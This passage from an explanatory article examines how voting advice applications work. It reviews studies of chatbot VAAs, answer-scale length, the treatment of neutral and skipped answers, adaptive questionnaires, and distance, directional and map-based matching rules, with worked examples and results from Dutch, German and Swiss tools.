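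The third experiment, with 159 people before the European elections of 2024, compared the chatbot with ordinary clickable buttons that gave the same information. It found no significant difference in how people rated the tools, what they knew or how often they took a side. People opened arguments, party positions and descriptions of the current situation more often with the buttons. Kamoen and colleagues infer that the benefits come from the information and that the chatbot format adds little. The results are consistent with that, but the experiment had no group without information and was small enough that it could have missed a modest difference.

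Typed questions were the chatbot's weak point. Users typed a question for only 1% to 3% of the statements, and the chatbot answered 48% of these questions correctly in the first experiment and 28% in the third. A large language model would interpret far more of them correctly, but it would also generate its own answers.

### Feeling informed and being informed

All three experiments measured both perceived and tested knowledge. For perceived knowledge, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the tool had helped them understand, for example, the parties' positions. For tested knowledge, they judged seven factual claims about the issues, such as whether the Netherlands currently stores CO₂ underground. In the next table, the comparison tool is the stripped VAA in experiments 1 and 2 and the VAA with clickable information in experiment 3.

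| Experiment and group | Perceived knowledge, chatbot | Perceived knowledge, comparison | Tested knowledge, chatbot | Tested knowledge, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, students | 4.68 | 4.12 | 3.11 | 3.02 |
| 2, less sophisticated | 4.79 | 4.36 | 2.69 | 2.37 |
| 2, more sophisticated | 4.94 | 4.06 | 4.08 | 3.94 |
| 3, less sophisticated | 4.72 | 4.96 | 2.74 | 2.44 |
| 3, more sophisticated | 4.85 | 5.10 | 3.31 | 3.58 |

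In the first two experiments, people who used the chatbot felt they had learned significantly more, but their test scores were not significantly better. The students with the chatbot were also much more likely to feel sufficiently informed to vote (4.78 against 3.72), though this result didn't replicate in the second experiment.

The test may not have been sensitive enough to detect what people learned. It had only seven questions, and most users never opened the description of the current situation for most statements, so they could not have learned those facts from the chatbot. An earlier experiment by Kamoen and Liebrecht found higher test scores with a chatbot, but the two tools it compared also had different layouts, and it was not run during an election. For now, the evidence that these chatbots make people feel better informed is much stronger than the evidence that they inform them.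 A gap between feeling informed and being informed could do harm if it makes users trust the match more than they should.

### What local politicians accept

In the Netherlands, parties help make municipal VAAs, so their views affect what builders can add. For *Enhancing Voting Advice Applications* (2026), van Veggel, Kamoen and Liebrecht held 18 interviews with local parties and two with council registrars in two large municipalities between December 2024 and January 2025.

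Most interviewees welcomed explanations of terms and of the current situation, but in 15 interviews they said that general definitions from the internet often don't suit local politics. In 14 interviews they wanted the parties' positions shown next to each statement, though some objected that users would then copy the positions of the party they already preferred. The politicians also have an interest in the explanatory texts, and one said that writing them "provides the opportunity to campaign a little".

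Interviewees in 13 interviews supported showing users arguments for and against a statement, without party names. The difficulty is deciding who selects the arguments. Interviewees in 16 interviews preferred arguments from the parties, while those in only five preferred arguments from independent experts. But more than half of those who discussed it disliked showing only the arguments that parties mention most often, because a more extreme party's reasons would then never appear. They were split on whether the tool should include emotional arguments at all.

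The interviewees wanted tight limits on AI. In 18 interviews they liked a chatbot with buttons and human-written answers, and most of those who discussed using AI to recognise typed questions accepted that too. In 16 they opposed letting a language model write freely, mainly because it might get facts wrong. A model restricted to a chosen set of sources, such as party programmes and council documents, was more popular. One interviewee still worried about the last 5% of answers, because those would get the attention.

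Language models have improved a lot since these interviews, so fears about accuracy may be less warranted now. But users are unlikely to catch the errors that remain. Van Veggel and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which 331 people in Germany used a conversational VAA built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, around the European elections of 2024. Most of them trusted its answers and didn't check them.

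### When the explanation is also a frame

Even an accurate explanation can push users to one side, because somebody has to decide which arguments to include, which comes first and what counts as background. One interviewee asked how much the arguments a tool leaves out also affect the advice people get. Another noticed that the researchers' own example had three arguments on each side, but four lines of text on one side and three on the other.

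Kamoen and colleagues always gave equal numbers of arguments for each side, because users might otherwise be swayed by the count. Work by Petty and Cacioppo from 1984 supports this concern. They found that people who don't care much about an issue may accept a message simply because it contains many arguments. But if one side's case is much weaker, giving three arguments for each makes the two look equally strong.

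It is unknown whether such explanations shift opinions. Because of privacy rules, the three experiments recorded only whether a user took a side, not which side. In the first experiment, neutral and skipped answers fell by about one and a half per user, out of thirty statements. The extra answers may reflect better understanding or whichever argument the user found most striking. If they all leaned the same way, the chatbot would favour some parties even though the formula never changed. The closest evidence is from the Utrecht headers, which had tiny effects, but they were only one or two words long, much shorter than a list of arguments.

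A better experiment would record users' full answers, compute their matches, and compare several explanations of the same statement. Comparing an explanation with none wouldn't be enough, because a user who learns something relevant may have good reason to change their answer. If two explanations that all parties consider fair led to different top matches, the difference would come from the framing.

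Builders can reduce the risk in the meantime. Holleman and Kamoen suggest that all parties should ideally approve the background texts in advance, as they did with the alternative wordings in Utrecht, although getting them to agree during a campaign was hard. Van de Pol favours showing the parties' own arguments without the party names, so that users have to judge the arguments themselves instead of following their favourite party.

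## Answer scales and unanswered questions

Once users understand a statement, they still have to fit their opinion into the answers on offer. On Austria's wahlkabine, the parties answer only yes or no (wahlkabine.at, 2024). StemWijzer and Wahl-O-Mat offer three answers, Smartvote offers four for most of its questions, and Kieskompas offers five. De Stem Van, a Dutch tool from 2014, had a slider, and its software stored each answer as a number from 0 to 100.

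### What the steps mean

A longer scale can record finer differences, but only if people can tell the steps apart. *Response Scales in Voting Advice Applications* (Rosema and Louwerse, 2016) reviews survey research suggesting that answers on two-point scales are less reliable than answers on five- or seven-point scales, and that reliability falls beyond ten points. Two options are quick to read and hard to misinterpret, but they force people who lean neither way to pick a side. People also differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale, so two users with the same opinion may give different answers.

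It is also unclear what the points on an answer scale represent. Rosema and Louwerse use the example of a seven-point scale for a statement about building a new road. Each point could represent a different policy, or the points could show how strongly a person prefers one of only two policies, building the road or not building it. The first reading makes sense for a question about how much to spend, and the second fits the road better.

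A distance formula applies the first reading to every statement. Suppose a voter mildly supports the road, at +1 on a scale from −2 to +2. A party that strongly supports it (+2) and a neutral party (0) are equally far from the voter, although only the first party shares the voter's support for the road. The directional model, which the next section covers, starts from the second reading.

StemWijzer doesn't ask users how strongly they agree. Its *Frequently asked questions* argues that people in a democracy vote for or against a proposal, so slight agreement does not matter. StemWijzer asks about importance separately, because otherwise users would have to answer two questions at once. Smartvote compromises by recording strength but giving it less weight than the choice between yes and no. It codes "yes", "rather yes", "rather no" and "no" as 100, 75, 25 and 0, according to its *Methodenbeschreibung*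 (2026), so moving from "rather yes" to "rather no" changes the value twice as much as moving from "yes" to "rather yes".

The five-statement example from the first section shows how a shorter scale can change a match. If we merge "completely agree" with "agree", and "completely disagree" with "disagree", the scores change as follows.

| | Agreement count, five answers | Agreement count, three answers | City-block distance, three answers | Squared Euclidean distance, three answers |
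|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | **3** | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Party B | 2 | **4** | **2** | 4 |
| Party C | 0 | 3 | **2** | **2** |

Under the agreement count, the top match changes from party A to party B. Party B was one step away from the voter on statements 3 and 5, and those answers counted as misses on the longer scale but now count as matches. City-block distance previously ranked party B first and now produces a tie between B and C. The top match under Euclidean distance stays the same.

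### From 101 points down to two

Rosema and Louwerse measured how often this happens to real users. They used the slider answers of 7,500 randomly selected users of De Stem Van, 2,500 each from Apeldoorn, Nijmegen and Zwolle, who had responded to 25 or 26 statements before the 2014 local elections. The parties had used the same slider. The researchers dropped users who gave a very extreme answer more than 90% of the time, since they had probably just clicked through, which left 7,318.

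They then divided the slider into 11 roughly equal segments, then 10, and so on down to two, and recalculated every match by Euclidean distance. The next table compares the results with those from the original 101-point scale. The same-top-match rate is the share of users who kept their top match, including those for whom it tied with other parties. For the correlation, the researchers correlated users' distances from each party on the original and reduced scales, then averaged the results across parties.

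| Points on the scale | Same-top-match rate (%) | Correlation of distances |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 89 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 89 | 0.99 |
| 9 | 88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 86 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 86 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 81 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 73 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 71 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 49 | 0.61 |

At five points the correlation is still 0.95, yet more than a quarter of users get a different party as their top match. The correlation is high if users who were far from a party stay far from it and users who were near stay near, but the top match depends on the gap between the two leading parties, which can be tiny. If a user's distances from two parties go from 40 and 41 to 41 and 40, the top match changes. A correlation of 0.95 allows typical shifts of about 0.3 standard deviations in each distance (√(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31), which is enough to change the order of two nearly tied parties.

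Part of the change comes from where the boundaries between the answers fall. The four-point scale gives the same top match as the eight-point scale for 79% of users, but the same as the seven-point scale for only 71%, probably because each of its four segments covers almost exactly two of the eight. The two-point and three-point scales give the same top match for only 54% of users.

The choice of answer scale affects moderate users' results the most. Across all pairs of scales, the correlation between a user's party scores on one scale and on the other was below 0.8 for people with very moderate answers and above 0.9 for those with the most extreme. An answer at the end of the slider stays at the end however many steps the scale has, but one near the middle can fall on either side of a boundary between steps.

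City-block distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance. The agreement count did much worse, and on very long scales its advice looked almost arbitrary, since a user and a party rarely choose the same point out of 101. Rosema and Louwerse built a two-dimensional map for Nijmegen from seven statements and recoded the answers to 11, 5 and 3 points. Between 66% and 76% of users kept their top match. When they built a new map for each scale, only 26% to 39% did, because the answers fitted two dimensions poorly and small changes in the data shifted the dimensions.

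The study recodes old slider answers rather than asking people again. A slider position of 60 becomes "neutral" on the three-point scale, but the person might well have clicked "agree". Rosema and Louwerse treat their figures as a minimum, because real users would also react to the scale itself, for example by avoiding or overusing its middle. This is plausible, but recoding can't prove it. Short answers that people choose themselves might also reflect their views better than answers made by dividing a slider into equal segments.

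Much of the extra precision of the 101-point scale may be noise, so a different winner on a shorter scale isn't necessarily a worse match. Rosema and Louwerse don't recommend a particular scale length, but they advise developers to present a ranked list with a small set of parties at the top instead of a single best match, because no VAA can reliably identify the best one.

### What a neutral answer is worth

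If a tool has a middle option, its designers also have to decide how close "neutral" is to the other answers. StemWijzer now uses the agreement count, so "neutral" matches only "neutral". Wahl-O-Mat places it halfway between "agree" and "disagree", according to bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). The table shows the points a party gets for one statement without extra weight.

| Tool and user's answer | Party agrees | Party is neutral | Party disagrees |
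|---|---|---|---|
| StemWijzer, user agrees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| StemWijzer, user is neutral | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, user agrees | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Wahl-O-Mat, user is neutral | 1 | 2 | 1 |

When a user agrees with a statement, StemWijzer gives a neutral party the same score as a party that disagrees, while Wahl-O-Mat gives the neutral party half the points for a full match. When a user answers neutral, only neutral parties gain an advantage, which equals the points for a full match in StemWijzer and half that in Wahl-O-Mat. If no party is neutral, a neutral answer leaves the parties in the same order as skipping the statement would.

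Wahl-O-Mat, Smartvote and StemWijzer ignore statements that the user skips, while De Stem Van did not let users skip any. Smartvote's candidates must answer every question to appear in the recommendations.

The bpb's worked example has 38 statements. The user skips two, answers "neutral" to seven and gives double weight to seven others, so a party can score at most 86 points. The top party scores 54, or 62.8%, and the bottom party 29, or 33.7%. If the user had also skipped the seven neutral statements, the top party would have scored 65.3% and the bottom party 26.4%. The bottom party's score falls so much because it was also neutral on three of the seven. The order stays the same here, but if the scores were closer, the difference could change which party comes first.

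For *Inwisselbaar of niet?*, Van Outersterp, Kamoen and Holleman (2016) asked 55 residents of the Dutch town of Helmond to fill in a StemWijzer-style tool and then interviewed them about their answers. The participants used the middle option and the skip option interchangeably, and too often chose the middle one when they had no opinion. They could explain the difference better when the interviewer asked directly, but they did not know how each choice affected their advice.

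In an earlier Greek study, which van Outersterp and colleagues set out to improve on, Baka, Figgou and Triga had 71 psychology students write down why they had chosen the middle option. About 45% of the reasons expressed a real dilemma, which is what the option is for. Another 25% came from indifference or lack of knowledge. In the remaining 30%, students disputed the statement itself. One student, for example, rejected a proposal to pay more attention to the rights of people born in Greece to Greek parents, because immigrants' rights deserved the same attention. The formula would match that student with any undecided party on this statement. The students worked on paper and gave their reasons afterwards, so the percentages are rough.

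### When users stop early

Some people quit the questionnaire with most of the questions unanswered. *Estimating the Recommendation Certainty in Candidate‐Based Voting Advice Applications* (Bachmann, van der Weijden and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 76% of Smartvote's users submit an incomplete questionnaire, and 34% answer fewer than 30 of the 75 questions. Smartvote averages the differences between the user's and a candidate's answers over the questions the user has answered, so a 70% match looks the same after 20 answers as after 75.

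Bachmann and colleagues developed a method to estimate how much an early result can still change. They define an early result's accuracy as its overlap with the final result. If 18 of the 36 candidates on a user's early list would also be on the list after all 75 answers, the accuracy is 50%. Nobody knows the final list during the questionnaire, so the method has to predict it.

The algorithm starts with the candidates, who have answered every question, and uses a statistical technique to place them on a two-dimensional map, with similar candidates close together. A model then estimates how likely someone at a given point on the map is to say yes to each question. A user's first few answers make some positions more probable than others. The algorithm draws many positions according to these probabilities, fills in the missing answers for each and computes the resulting list of candidates.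 The estimate is the average overlap between these predicted lists and the early list. It works because the two kinds of list tend to be wrong in different ways at first and converge only as both approach the final list.

The researchers tested this on 1,029 candidates and a representative sample of 1,122 voters in the canton of Zurich, using data from the 2023 national elections. With 100 draws, the estimate was off by 6.3 percentage points on average. A simple progress bar that rises evenly from 0% to 100% was off by 10.2 points, and the average course of earlier users was off by 9.3. The errors were larger for users who had unusual combinations of opinions, gave many neutral answers or had many similar candidates close to their views.

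Reliable results require many answers. After 15 questions, only half of the candidates on both the early list and the most likely predicted list were also on the final list. After 35 questions, nearly half the questionnaire, the share was three-quarters. The algorithm can show fewer wrong names early on by naming only candidates who appear in at least 70% of the predicted lists, but then it has few names to show. All these figures count the 75-question result as correct, so they measure how complete a recommendation is, not whether the candidates suit the voter. They also leave out the order of the candidates and any weights the user sets.

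Bachmann and colleagues then tested several displays on 130 paid participants in Zurich, 27 of whom they excluded from the analysis. People who saw no estimate answered 56 questions on average. Those who saw the names of candidates likely to stay on their list answered 68. Those who saw a bar showing the real estimate of certainty answered 63, while those who saw a bar that deliberately exaggerated certainty answered 49. Users said the display had not influenced them, and they did not rate the exaggerated bar as significantly less accurate than the real one. The groups had about 20 people each, so the averages are imprecise. Seeing candidates' names early might also sway later answers, but the experiment did not test this.

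### Choosing the next question

If many people stop early, the tool can ask the most informative questions first. Smartvote has a "rapid version" of 31 questions that its researchers selected by hand. Bachmann, Sarasua and Bernstein calculated in *Fast and Adaptive Questionnaires for Voting Advice Applications* (2024) that the rapid version's list of candidates overlaps with the full version's by only about 40%.

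Their adaptive questionnaire uses the same kind of map. After each answer, it calculates what a yes or a no to each remaining question would reveal about the others, and weights the two outcomes by their probability. It then asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty. One measure of uncertainty about an answer is 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a yes. This is 0.5 when yes and no are equally likely and 0.18 when p is 0.9, so a question with a predictable answer is rarely worth asking.

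In simulations with data from the 2019 Swiss election, nine adaptive questions matched the accuracy of the rapid version's 31, and 31 adaptive questions gave 74% accuracy. But the 290 simulated users were candidates, and the researchers had reduced their answers to yes or no. Politicians probably hold more predictable combinations of opinions than voters do, so the gain for real users may be smaller.

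In *IRT for voting advice applications*, Sigfrid (2024) tested a similar idea for parties, using answers from a Swedish survey panel. The method favours questions on the dimension that separates the parties nearest to the user. If two nearby parties differ on social issues but not on the economy, another economic question would do little to decide between them. After about five questions, 79% of users already matched with the party they would get at the end, compared with 63% when the questions came in a fixed order. In simulations, the advantage was larger with more parties.

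The full Swedish test had only 12 statements, because the others did not fit either of the two scales or lacked party positions. The method also matches people by their position on a map, which is too crude for choosing among hundreds of candidates. Bachmann and colleagues put the accuracy of that approach on Smartvote at 16%, even when a user answers every question. Because each answer determines the next question, editors also can't group statements by topic, though grouping might help users answer consistently.

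Bachmann and colleagues also include the predicted answers in the match. This alone raises the rapid version's accuracy from 40% to 47%, but part of a user's match then rests on opinions they never gave. A tool could instead use the predictions only to choose questions, and compute the match from the user's own answers. In the simulations, the predicted answers added roughly 7 to 15 percentage points to accuracy, so an adaptive questionnaire without them should still be much more accurate than the rapid version.

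## Measuring the distance between a user and a party

Once a user has answered the statements, the tool has to combine thirty or more differences into one number for each party. The three basic rules weigh large disagreements against small ones differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, a full "yes" against a full "no" counts as much as four differences of 25 under city-block distance, sixteen under Euclidean distance, and one under the agreement count.

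The makers of a VAA choose one distance rule for everybody, though different users have reason to want different rules. Someone who can accept a party that is a little too cautious on every issue, but not one that flatly opposes them on a few, would do better with Euclidean distance. Someone who regards "rather yes" as evasive would do better with the agreement count.

### Turning a distance into a percentage

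Berdoz and colleagues set out how Smartvote turned Euclidean distance into a score for the Swiss elections of 2019 and 2023. If d is the distance between a voter and a candidate, leaving aside any weights the voter has set, then:

score = 100 × (1 − d / d_max)

Here d_max is the largest possible distance, between a person at 100 on every question and a person at 0 on all of them. With n questions, it equals 100√n. A score of 100 therefore means no difference, and a score of 0 means opposite extremes on every question.

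The Euclidean score is 100 minus the square root of the average squared difference. The city-block score is 100 minus the ordinary average difference, which is never larger than that square root, so the same answers never get a lower percentage under city-block distance and often get a much higher one. If a candidate gives the voter's exact answer to 60 of 75 questions and takes the opposite extreme on the other 15, the city-block score is 80% and the Euclidean score is 55%. In the five-statement example from the first section, party A, which twice takes the opposite extreme, gets 60% under city-block distance and 37% under Euclidean distance. Party C, which differs from the voter by small, steady amounts, gets 70% and 68%.

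Berdoz and colleagues found that even the top candidate scored below 70% for many Smartvote users, which they attribute largely to the number of questions. Suppose 1,000 candidates pick at random among four answers: 0, 25, 75 and 100. With five questions, each candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving exactly the user's answers, so the odds are better than even that at least one scores 100%. With 75 questions, close and distant answers average out, and nearly all the candidates get similar scores. The best of the thousand would then reach only about 56% under Euclidean distance, or about 69% under city-block distance.

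A candidate who shares a user's views on taxes probably shares some of their other views too, so the best scores are higher than they would be if candidates answered at random. But a long questionnaire still leaves many chances to disagree, so a top score of 65% may be a good match. The score means little until the user compares it with the other candidates' scores, and it isn't comparable to a percentage from another tool that has a different formula or fewer questions.

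### Why distance favours the middle

If users are spread evenly over five answers, scored from 0 to 100 in steps of 25, a party that picks the middle answer differs from them by 30 on average, and a party that picks either end differs by 50. With squared differences, the averages are 1,250 for the middle and 3,750 for an end, which is three times as large. Under the agreement count, every answer matches one user in five, so the middle has no advantage.

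Berdoz and colleagues measured how much this matters by recalculating the recommendations for almost 486,000 Smartvote users from 2023. For each user, they counted as many top candidates as the canton had seats. A party's visibility is its share of these places across all users, and the table gives it for five of the parties.

| Party | Euclidean distance (%) | City-block distance (%) | Agreement count (%) |
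|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats (left) | 14.8 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Greens (left) | 12.3 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| Green Liberals (centre) | 15.1 | 14.2 | 13.0 |
| The Centre | 21.9 | 19.7 | 16.1 |
| Swiss People's Party (right) | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.3 |

The Centre gets over a third more places under Euclidean distance than under the agreement count, while the Swiss People's Party gets almost a quarter fewer. Candidates can exploit this by softening their answers.

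Until 2010, Smartvote used a version of city-block distance that removed the advantage of the middle. It gave a bonus when voter and candidate shared a strong opinion, so that each of the five possible answers had the same total distance from all five. On the 2023 data, that rule would cut The Centre's share to 13.1% and raise the Social Democrats' to 21.8%.

Moderate parties' advantage may not need correcting. A moderate party is closer to more people than a party at one end, so if closeness is what counts, a tool is accurate when it recommends the moderate party more often. The case for a correction is stronger if candidates who answer "rather yes" are often hedging.

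### Being on the same side

*Matching voters to parties* (Wagner and Ruusuvirta, 2012) showed that most VAAs base a match mainly on how close the user's positions are to the party's, with some elements of other theories of voting. The main alternative is the directional model, proposed by Rabinowitz and Macdonald in 1989, which treats the points on an answer scale as degrees of support for one of two sides.

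The rule needs a scale with neutral at zero. It multiplies the user's answer to each statement by the party's, then adds the products to get v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + … . A product is positive if both are on the same side, negative if they are on opposite sides, and zero if either is neutral. The party with the highest total is the top match. In the five-statement example, that is party B, which scores 4 + 4 + 2 − 2 + 2 = 10. Party A scores 4 + 4 + 1 − 4 − 4 = 1, and party C scores 2 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 6.

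This solves the earlier problem of the voter who mildly supports a new road (+1), since a neutral party now scores 0 and a strongly supportive one scores 2. But a party that mildly supports the road, exactly as the voter does, scores only 1, because the directional model always gives a higher score to the more forceful party on the user's side.

As a result, it can fail a self-match test, which checks whether a user who gives exactly the same answers as a party gets that party as the top match. Suppose a fourth party, D, has the same views as the voter in the example, and a new user gives the same answers as party C. Party C scores 3 with this user, but party D scores 6. Under any of the three basic rules, no party can outscore one whose answers are identical to the user's.

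EUVox, a VAA for the European elections of 2014, used a hybrid of the directional model and city-block distance. Its makers turned the directional score into a distance and averaged the two. For a user who mildly agrees with a statement, the hybrid distances are:

| Party's answer | Hybrid distance |
|---|---|
| Completely agree | 50 |
| Agree | 37.5 |
| Neutral | 75 |
| Disagree | 112.5 |
| Completely disagree | 150 |

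The party with the user's exact view comes first again, but the forceful ally now ranks above the neutral party. The hybrid also passes the self-match test, because whatever the user answers, the closest party is one that gave the same answer. Shared strong opinions still count for more, though, since two people who completely agree with a statement have a distance of 0 and two who mildly agree with it have a distance of 37.5.

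The angular rule is another way to adjust the directional model. It compares only the pattern of the answers, treating the user's and the party's as two arrows from the neutral point and measuring the angle between them. This is the same as dividing the directional score by the lengths of both arrows, so a party gains nothing by answering everything more forcefully.

| | Directional score (most wins) | Hybrid distance (least wins) | Angle (least wins) |
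|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 1 | 437.5 | 87° |
| Party B | **10** | **250** | 50° |
| Party C | 6 | 325 | **33°** |

Party C has a lower directional score than party B because its answers are mild, but it ranks higher by angle because it never takes the opposite side from the voter.

### Political maps

A political map replaces the statement-by-statement comparison with a few averages. Otjes and Louwerse (2014), in *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications*, describe how Kieskompas and its sister tools in other countries build their maps. The makers choose three to five statements for each issue and assign each statement to one of two dimensions, usually economic (left to right) and cultural (progressive to conservative). They also decide which answer counts as left-wing or progressive. The position of a party or user on a dimension is the average of their answers to its statements.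 In these tools the map is the only or main form of advice, and the nearest party is the user's match. Smartvote's spider-web graph only illustrates a result calculated from the full set of answers.

Averaging lets differences cancel out. In the five-statement example, suppose statements 1, 2 and 5 form one dimension, statements 3 and 4 form the other, and agreement counts in the same direction for every statement. The voter's averages are (2 + 2 − 2)/3 = 0.67 and (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Party C's are (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67 and (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Party C therefore sits on the same spot as the voter, although their answers differ on every statement. If party C changed its answer on statement 1 to match the voter's, it would move away from the voter on the map.

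The result also depends on the direction the makers assign to each statement. If they counted disagreeing with statements 4 and 5 in the same direction as agreeing with the others, the voter would move to 2 and 1.5. Party B would then be closest, at a distance of 1.05, with party C at 1.67.

Makers sometimes get directions wrong. The Belgian map counted it as progressive to agree that people should be allowed to say what they want even if it is discriminatory, but the far-right Vlaams Belang supported this most. In Sweden, adopting the euro counted as progressive, though right-wing parties were more likely to want it.

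#### One map for ten countries

An average is meaningful only if the statements behind it belong together. For example, a party that supports a strongly right-wing proposal should usually support a mildly right-wing one as well. Otjes and Louwerse tested this for ten national tools built on the same two-dimensional model by applying a statistic called Loevinger's H to the parties' answers. H is 1 when the statements form a perfect scale and 0 when the answers are unrelated. By the usual benchmarks, a value below 0.3 is very poor and one above 0.5 is strong. The last column of the table shows how many dimensions the researchers needed when they grouped the statements by the parties' actual answers.

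| Country | H, left-right | H, progressive-conservative | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.77 | 0.33 | 1 |
| France | 0.70 | 0.44 | 2 |
| Canada | 0.67 | 0.35 | 2 |
| Portugal | 0.58 | 0.32 | 2 |
| Egypt | 0.57 | 0.42 | 2 |
| Morocco | 0.53 | 0.16 | 2 |
| Belgium | 0.52 | 0.26 | 3 |
| Turkey | 0.42 | 0.21 | 3 |
| Netherlands | 0.40 | 0.47 | 2 |
| Tunisia | 0.30 | −0.03 | 3 |

The items on the left-right scales mostly correlate with one another, but those on the cultural scales mostly don't. The cultural scales combine subjects such as religion, migration, the environment and foreign policy, assuming that a party that is conservative on one will be conservative on the rest. In Turkey and the Arab countries, the model treated religious parties as anti-Western, but some secular parties opposed the West and some religious parties had moderate views on foreign policy.

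Even when a country needs two dimensions, they may not be the economic and cultural ones. In Canada, 27 of the 30 statements, economic and cultural alike, formed a single scale. In France, the second dimension was the European Union. In the Netherlands, it was mostly welfare state reform, which the social-liberal D66 supported and populists on both the left and the right opposed. The Dutch map hid this conflict by averaging those statements into the left-right score. Egypt was the only case where the parties' answers separated into something like the model's economic and cultural dimensions.

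The number of dimensions is less certain than the weakness of the cultural scales. The grouping procedure could select statements freely and reverse their direction, and with only a handful of parties in a country, some statements will fit together by chance. Otjes and Louwerse ask makers not to rely on such a procedure alone, but to check their dimensions against the data and explain publicly why they chose them. Mapping a whole continent is harder still. In *Design challenges in cross-national VAAs*, Louwerse and Otjes (2012) found that the scales of the EU Profiler, a tool for the 2009 European elections, were less reliable in Central and Eastern Europe than in the West.

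Maps fit voters even less well than parties. Otjes and Louwerse report that Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel analysed the answers of a sample of Kieskompas's 1.7 million users in 2006, expecting four dimensions, and found six, only one of which was purely economic. In Smartvote's 2023 data, Berdoz and colleagues found that three dimensions capture more than half of the variation in the candidates' answers but only about 30% of the variation in the voters'. Even a map that describes the parties well therefore leaves out most of the differences between users.

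#### Other models, other advice

StemWijzer shows no map, but its formula also implies a model of political space, in which each statement is a separate dimension. *The design effects of voting advice applications* compared several spatial models and distance rules and found that a majority of StemWijzer's users would have received different advice under another spatial model. The choice of method also strongly affected how often the tool named a particular party as the best match.

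Changing the distance rule alone probably accounts for the smaller part of this. With StemWijzer's three answers, the basic rules differ only in how they treat "neutral". Merging thirty statements into a few averages changes much more. The result doesn't show that StemWijzer's own advice was wrong, because showing that would require knowing which model is right.

### What counts as a correct match

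A common test, which Kleinnijenhuis and Krouwel used, is how closely the advice matches the parties people prefer or vote for. Mendez's *Matching voters with political parties and candidates* (2012) compared four algorithms on data from four VAA experiments. Rosema and Louwerse report that the directional model predicted people's preferences slightly better than Euclidean distance did.

That ranking may not hold everywhere. Some research suggests that closeness predicts votes best where parties are less polarised, and that the directional model does so where they are more polarised. In *Modelling Proximity Versus Directional Logic in VAAs*, Mendez tests such theories with VAA data from different countries. Vassil, Solvak and colleagues, in *It is Not Your Preferences That Count*, compare the formulas of Wahl-O-Mat, Smartvote and the EU Profiler with several alternatives. Their preliminary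 findings favour linear measures, such as city-block distance, over non-linear ones.

Berdoz and colleagues ran the preference test on Smartvote, which recommends both individual candidates and parties' lists of candidates. They checked how often a user's top list came from the party the user had named as their favourite. They also measured how often users disagreed with their recommended candidates on questions the users had marked as especially important.

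| Rule | Top list from preferred party (%) | Disagreement on important questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| City-block distance | **41.8** | 11.0 |
| Euclidean distance | 41.0 | 7.8 |
| Angular rule | 40.2 | **7.0** |
| Hybrid (EUVox) | 40.2 | 10.1 |
| Agreement count | 35.7 | 15.0 |

Fewer than two points separate the first four rules on the preference test, so it gives little reason to choose one of them over another. It is more useful for identifying rules that do badly. Berdoz and colleagues also tried Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the fact that answers to related questions tend to go together, but this rule found the preferred party for only 29% of users. The agreement count's low figure is harder to interpret because Smartvote's questions have between four and seven possible answers, which makes exact agreement rarer than in a tool with three.

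Different rules do better in the other column, partly for reasons that have little to do with distance. The Euclidean and angular formulas square the user's weights along with the differences, so a question with double weight counts four times as much, instead of twice as much as it does under the other rules.

#### The trouble with prediction

A tool that only predicts how people will vote adds nothing to what they already know. The most accurate one would ask users which party they intend to vote for and repeat the answer. A maker could also raise the success rate by giving every large party a few extra points, because large parties get more votes, but this would make the comparison of policies worse.

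Judging a rule by how well it predicts votes also makes voters' mistaken beliefs about the parties the standard, just as choosing statements to fit voting intentions does. This becomes a practical problem when a computer learns the rule from past users. *Learning VAAs* proposes a system that learns from users' answers and voting intentions how much each statement should count and how far apart the answers to it are. A reviewer objected that misinformation about parties is not random, so the system could learn it from some users and pass it on to others. The researchers then trained the system only on people who had at least finished high school, were very interested in politics and said they had chosen their party because its ideas were closest to their own. That should reduce the problem, but the rule applied to everyone then comes from a politically engaged minority.

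Still, votes do show something about what people care about. In Spain, EUVox matched users with parties on policy answers alone, ignoring region, and *Learning VAAs* argues that this led it to recommend nationalist parties too often. Many voters care more about the unity of Spain than one statement among thirty would suggest. A maker who never looked at real votes could easily miss this.

#### The case for faithful measurement

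The alternative is to judge a match by how accurately it reflects the agreement between the user's views and the party's positions, regardless of how the user votes. Rosema and Louwerse take this view, arguing that VAAs should give a well-reasoned assessment of how well each party fits the user rather than forecast the user's vote.

We can show that some rules fail this standard without any data on votes. A party that gives the same answer as the user to every statement should never rank below one that doesn't, and a party should not fall in the ranking because it moves closer to the user on one statement. The three basic rules and the EUVox hybrid meet both conditions. The directional model meets neither, since a party loses points when it softens its support to match the user's. A map can break the second condition, as it did when party C adopted the voter's answer to statement 1 and fell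 in the ranking.

Supporters of the directional model could reply that these conditions already assume what is in dispute. If an answer of +1 means "I want the road, but not very much", the party that will fight hardest for the road may serve this voter better than one that matches their lukewarm answer. The argument then depends on what people mean by their answers, which makers could find out by asking them.

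Designers can't choose between the agreement count, city-block distance and Euclidean distance by asking which is faithful to a user's answers, because all three report those answers accurately. The measures differ only in how many small disagreements count as much as one large one. Rosema and Louwerse call the debate about the right logic "still open".

A better test than past votes would be to show people the complete answers of several parties, without the names, ask which party suits them best, and see which formula comes closest to their judgements. Party loyalty and mistaken beliefs about the parties would have much less influence, and the judgements would show how people weigh small disagreements against large ones. This may well differ from person to person, in which case any single formula, however carefully chosen, will rank the parties wrongly for some users.

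## Weighting what matters most

Two people can give identical answers to every statement and still be better served by different parties, because one cares mostly about taxes and the other about nuclear power. Many tools therefore let users adjust how much each statement counts. Without weights, every statement counts equally for everybody, which few users would choose.

### Who sets the weights

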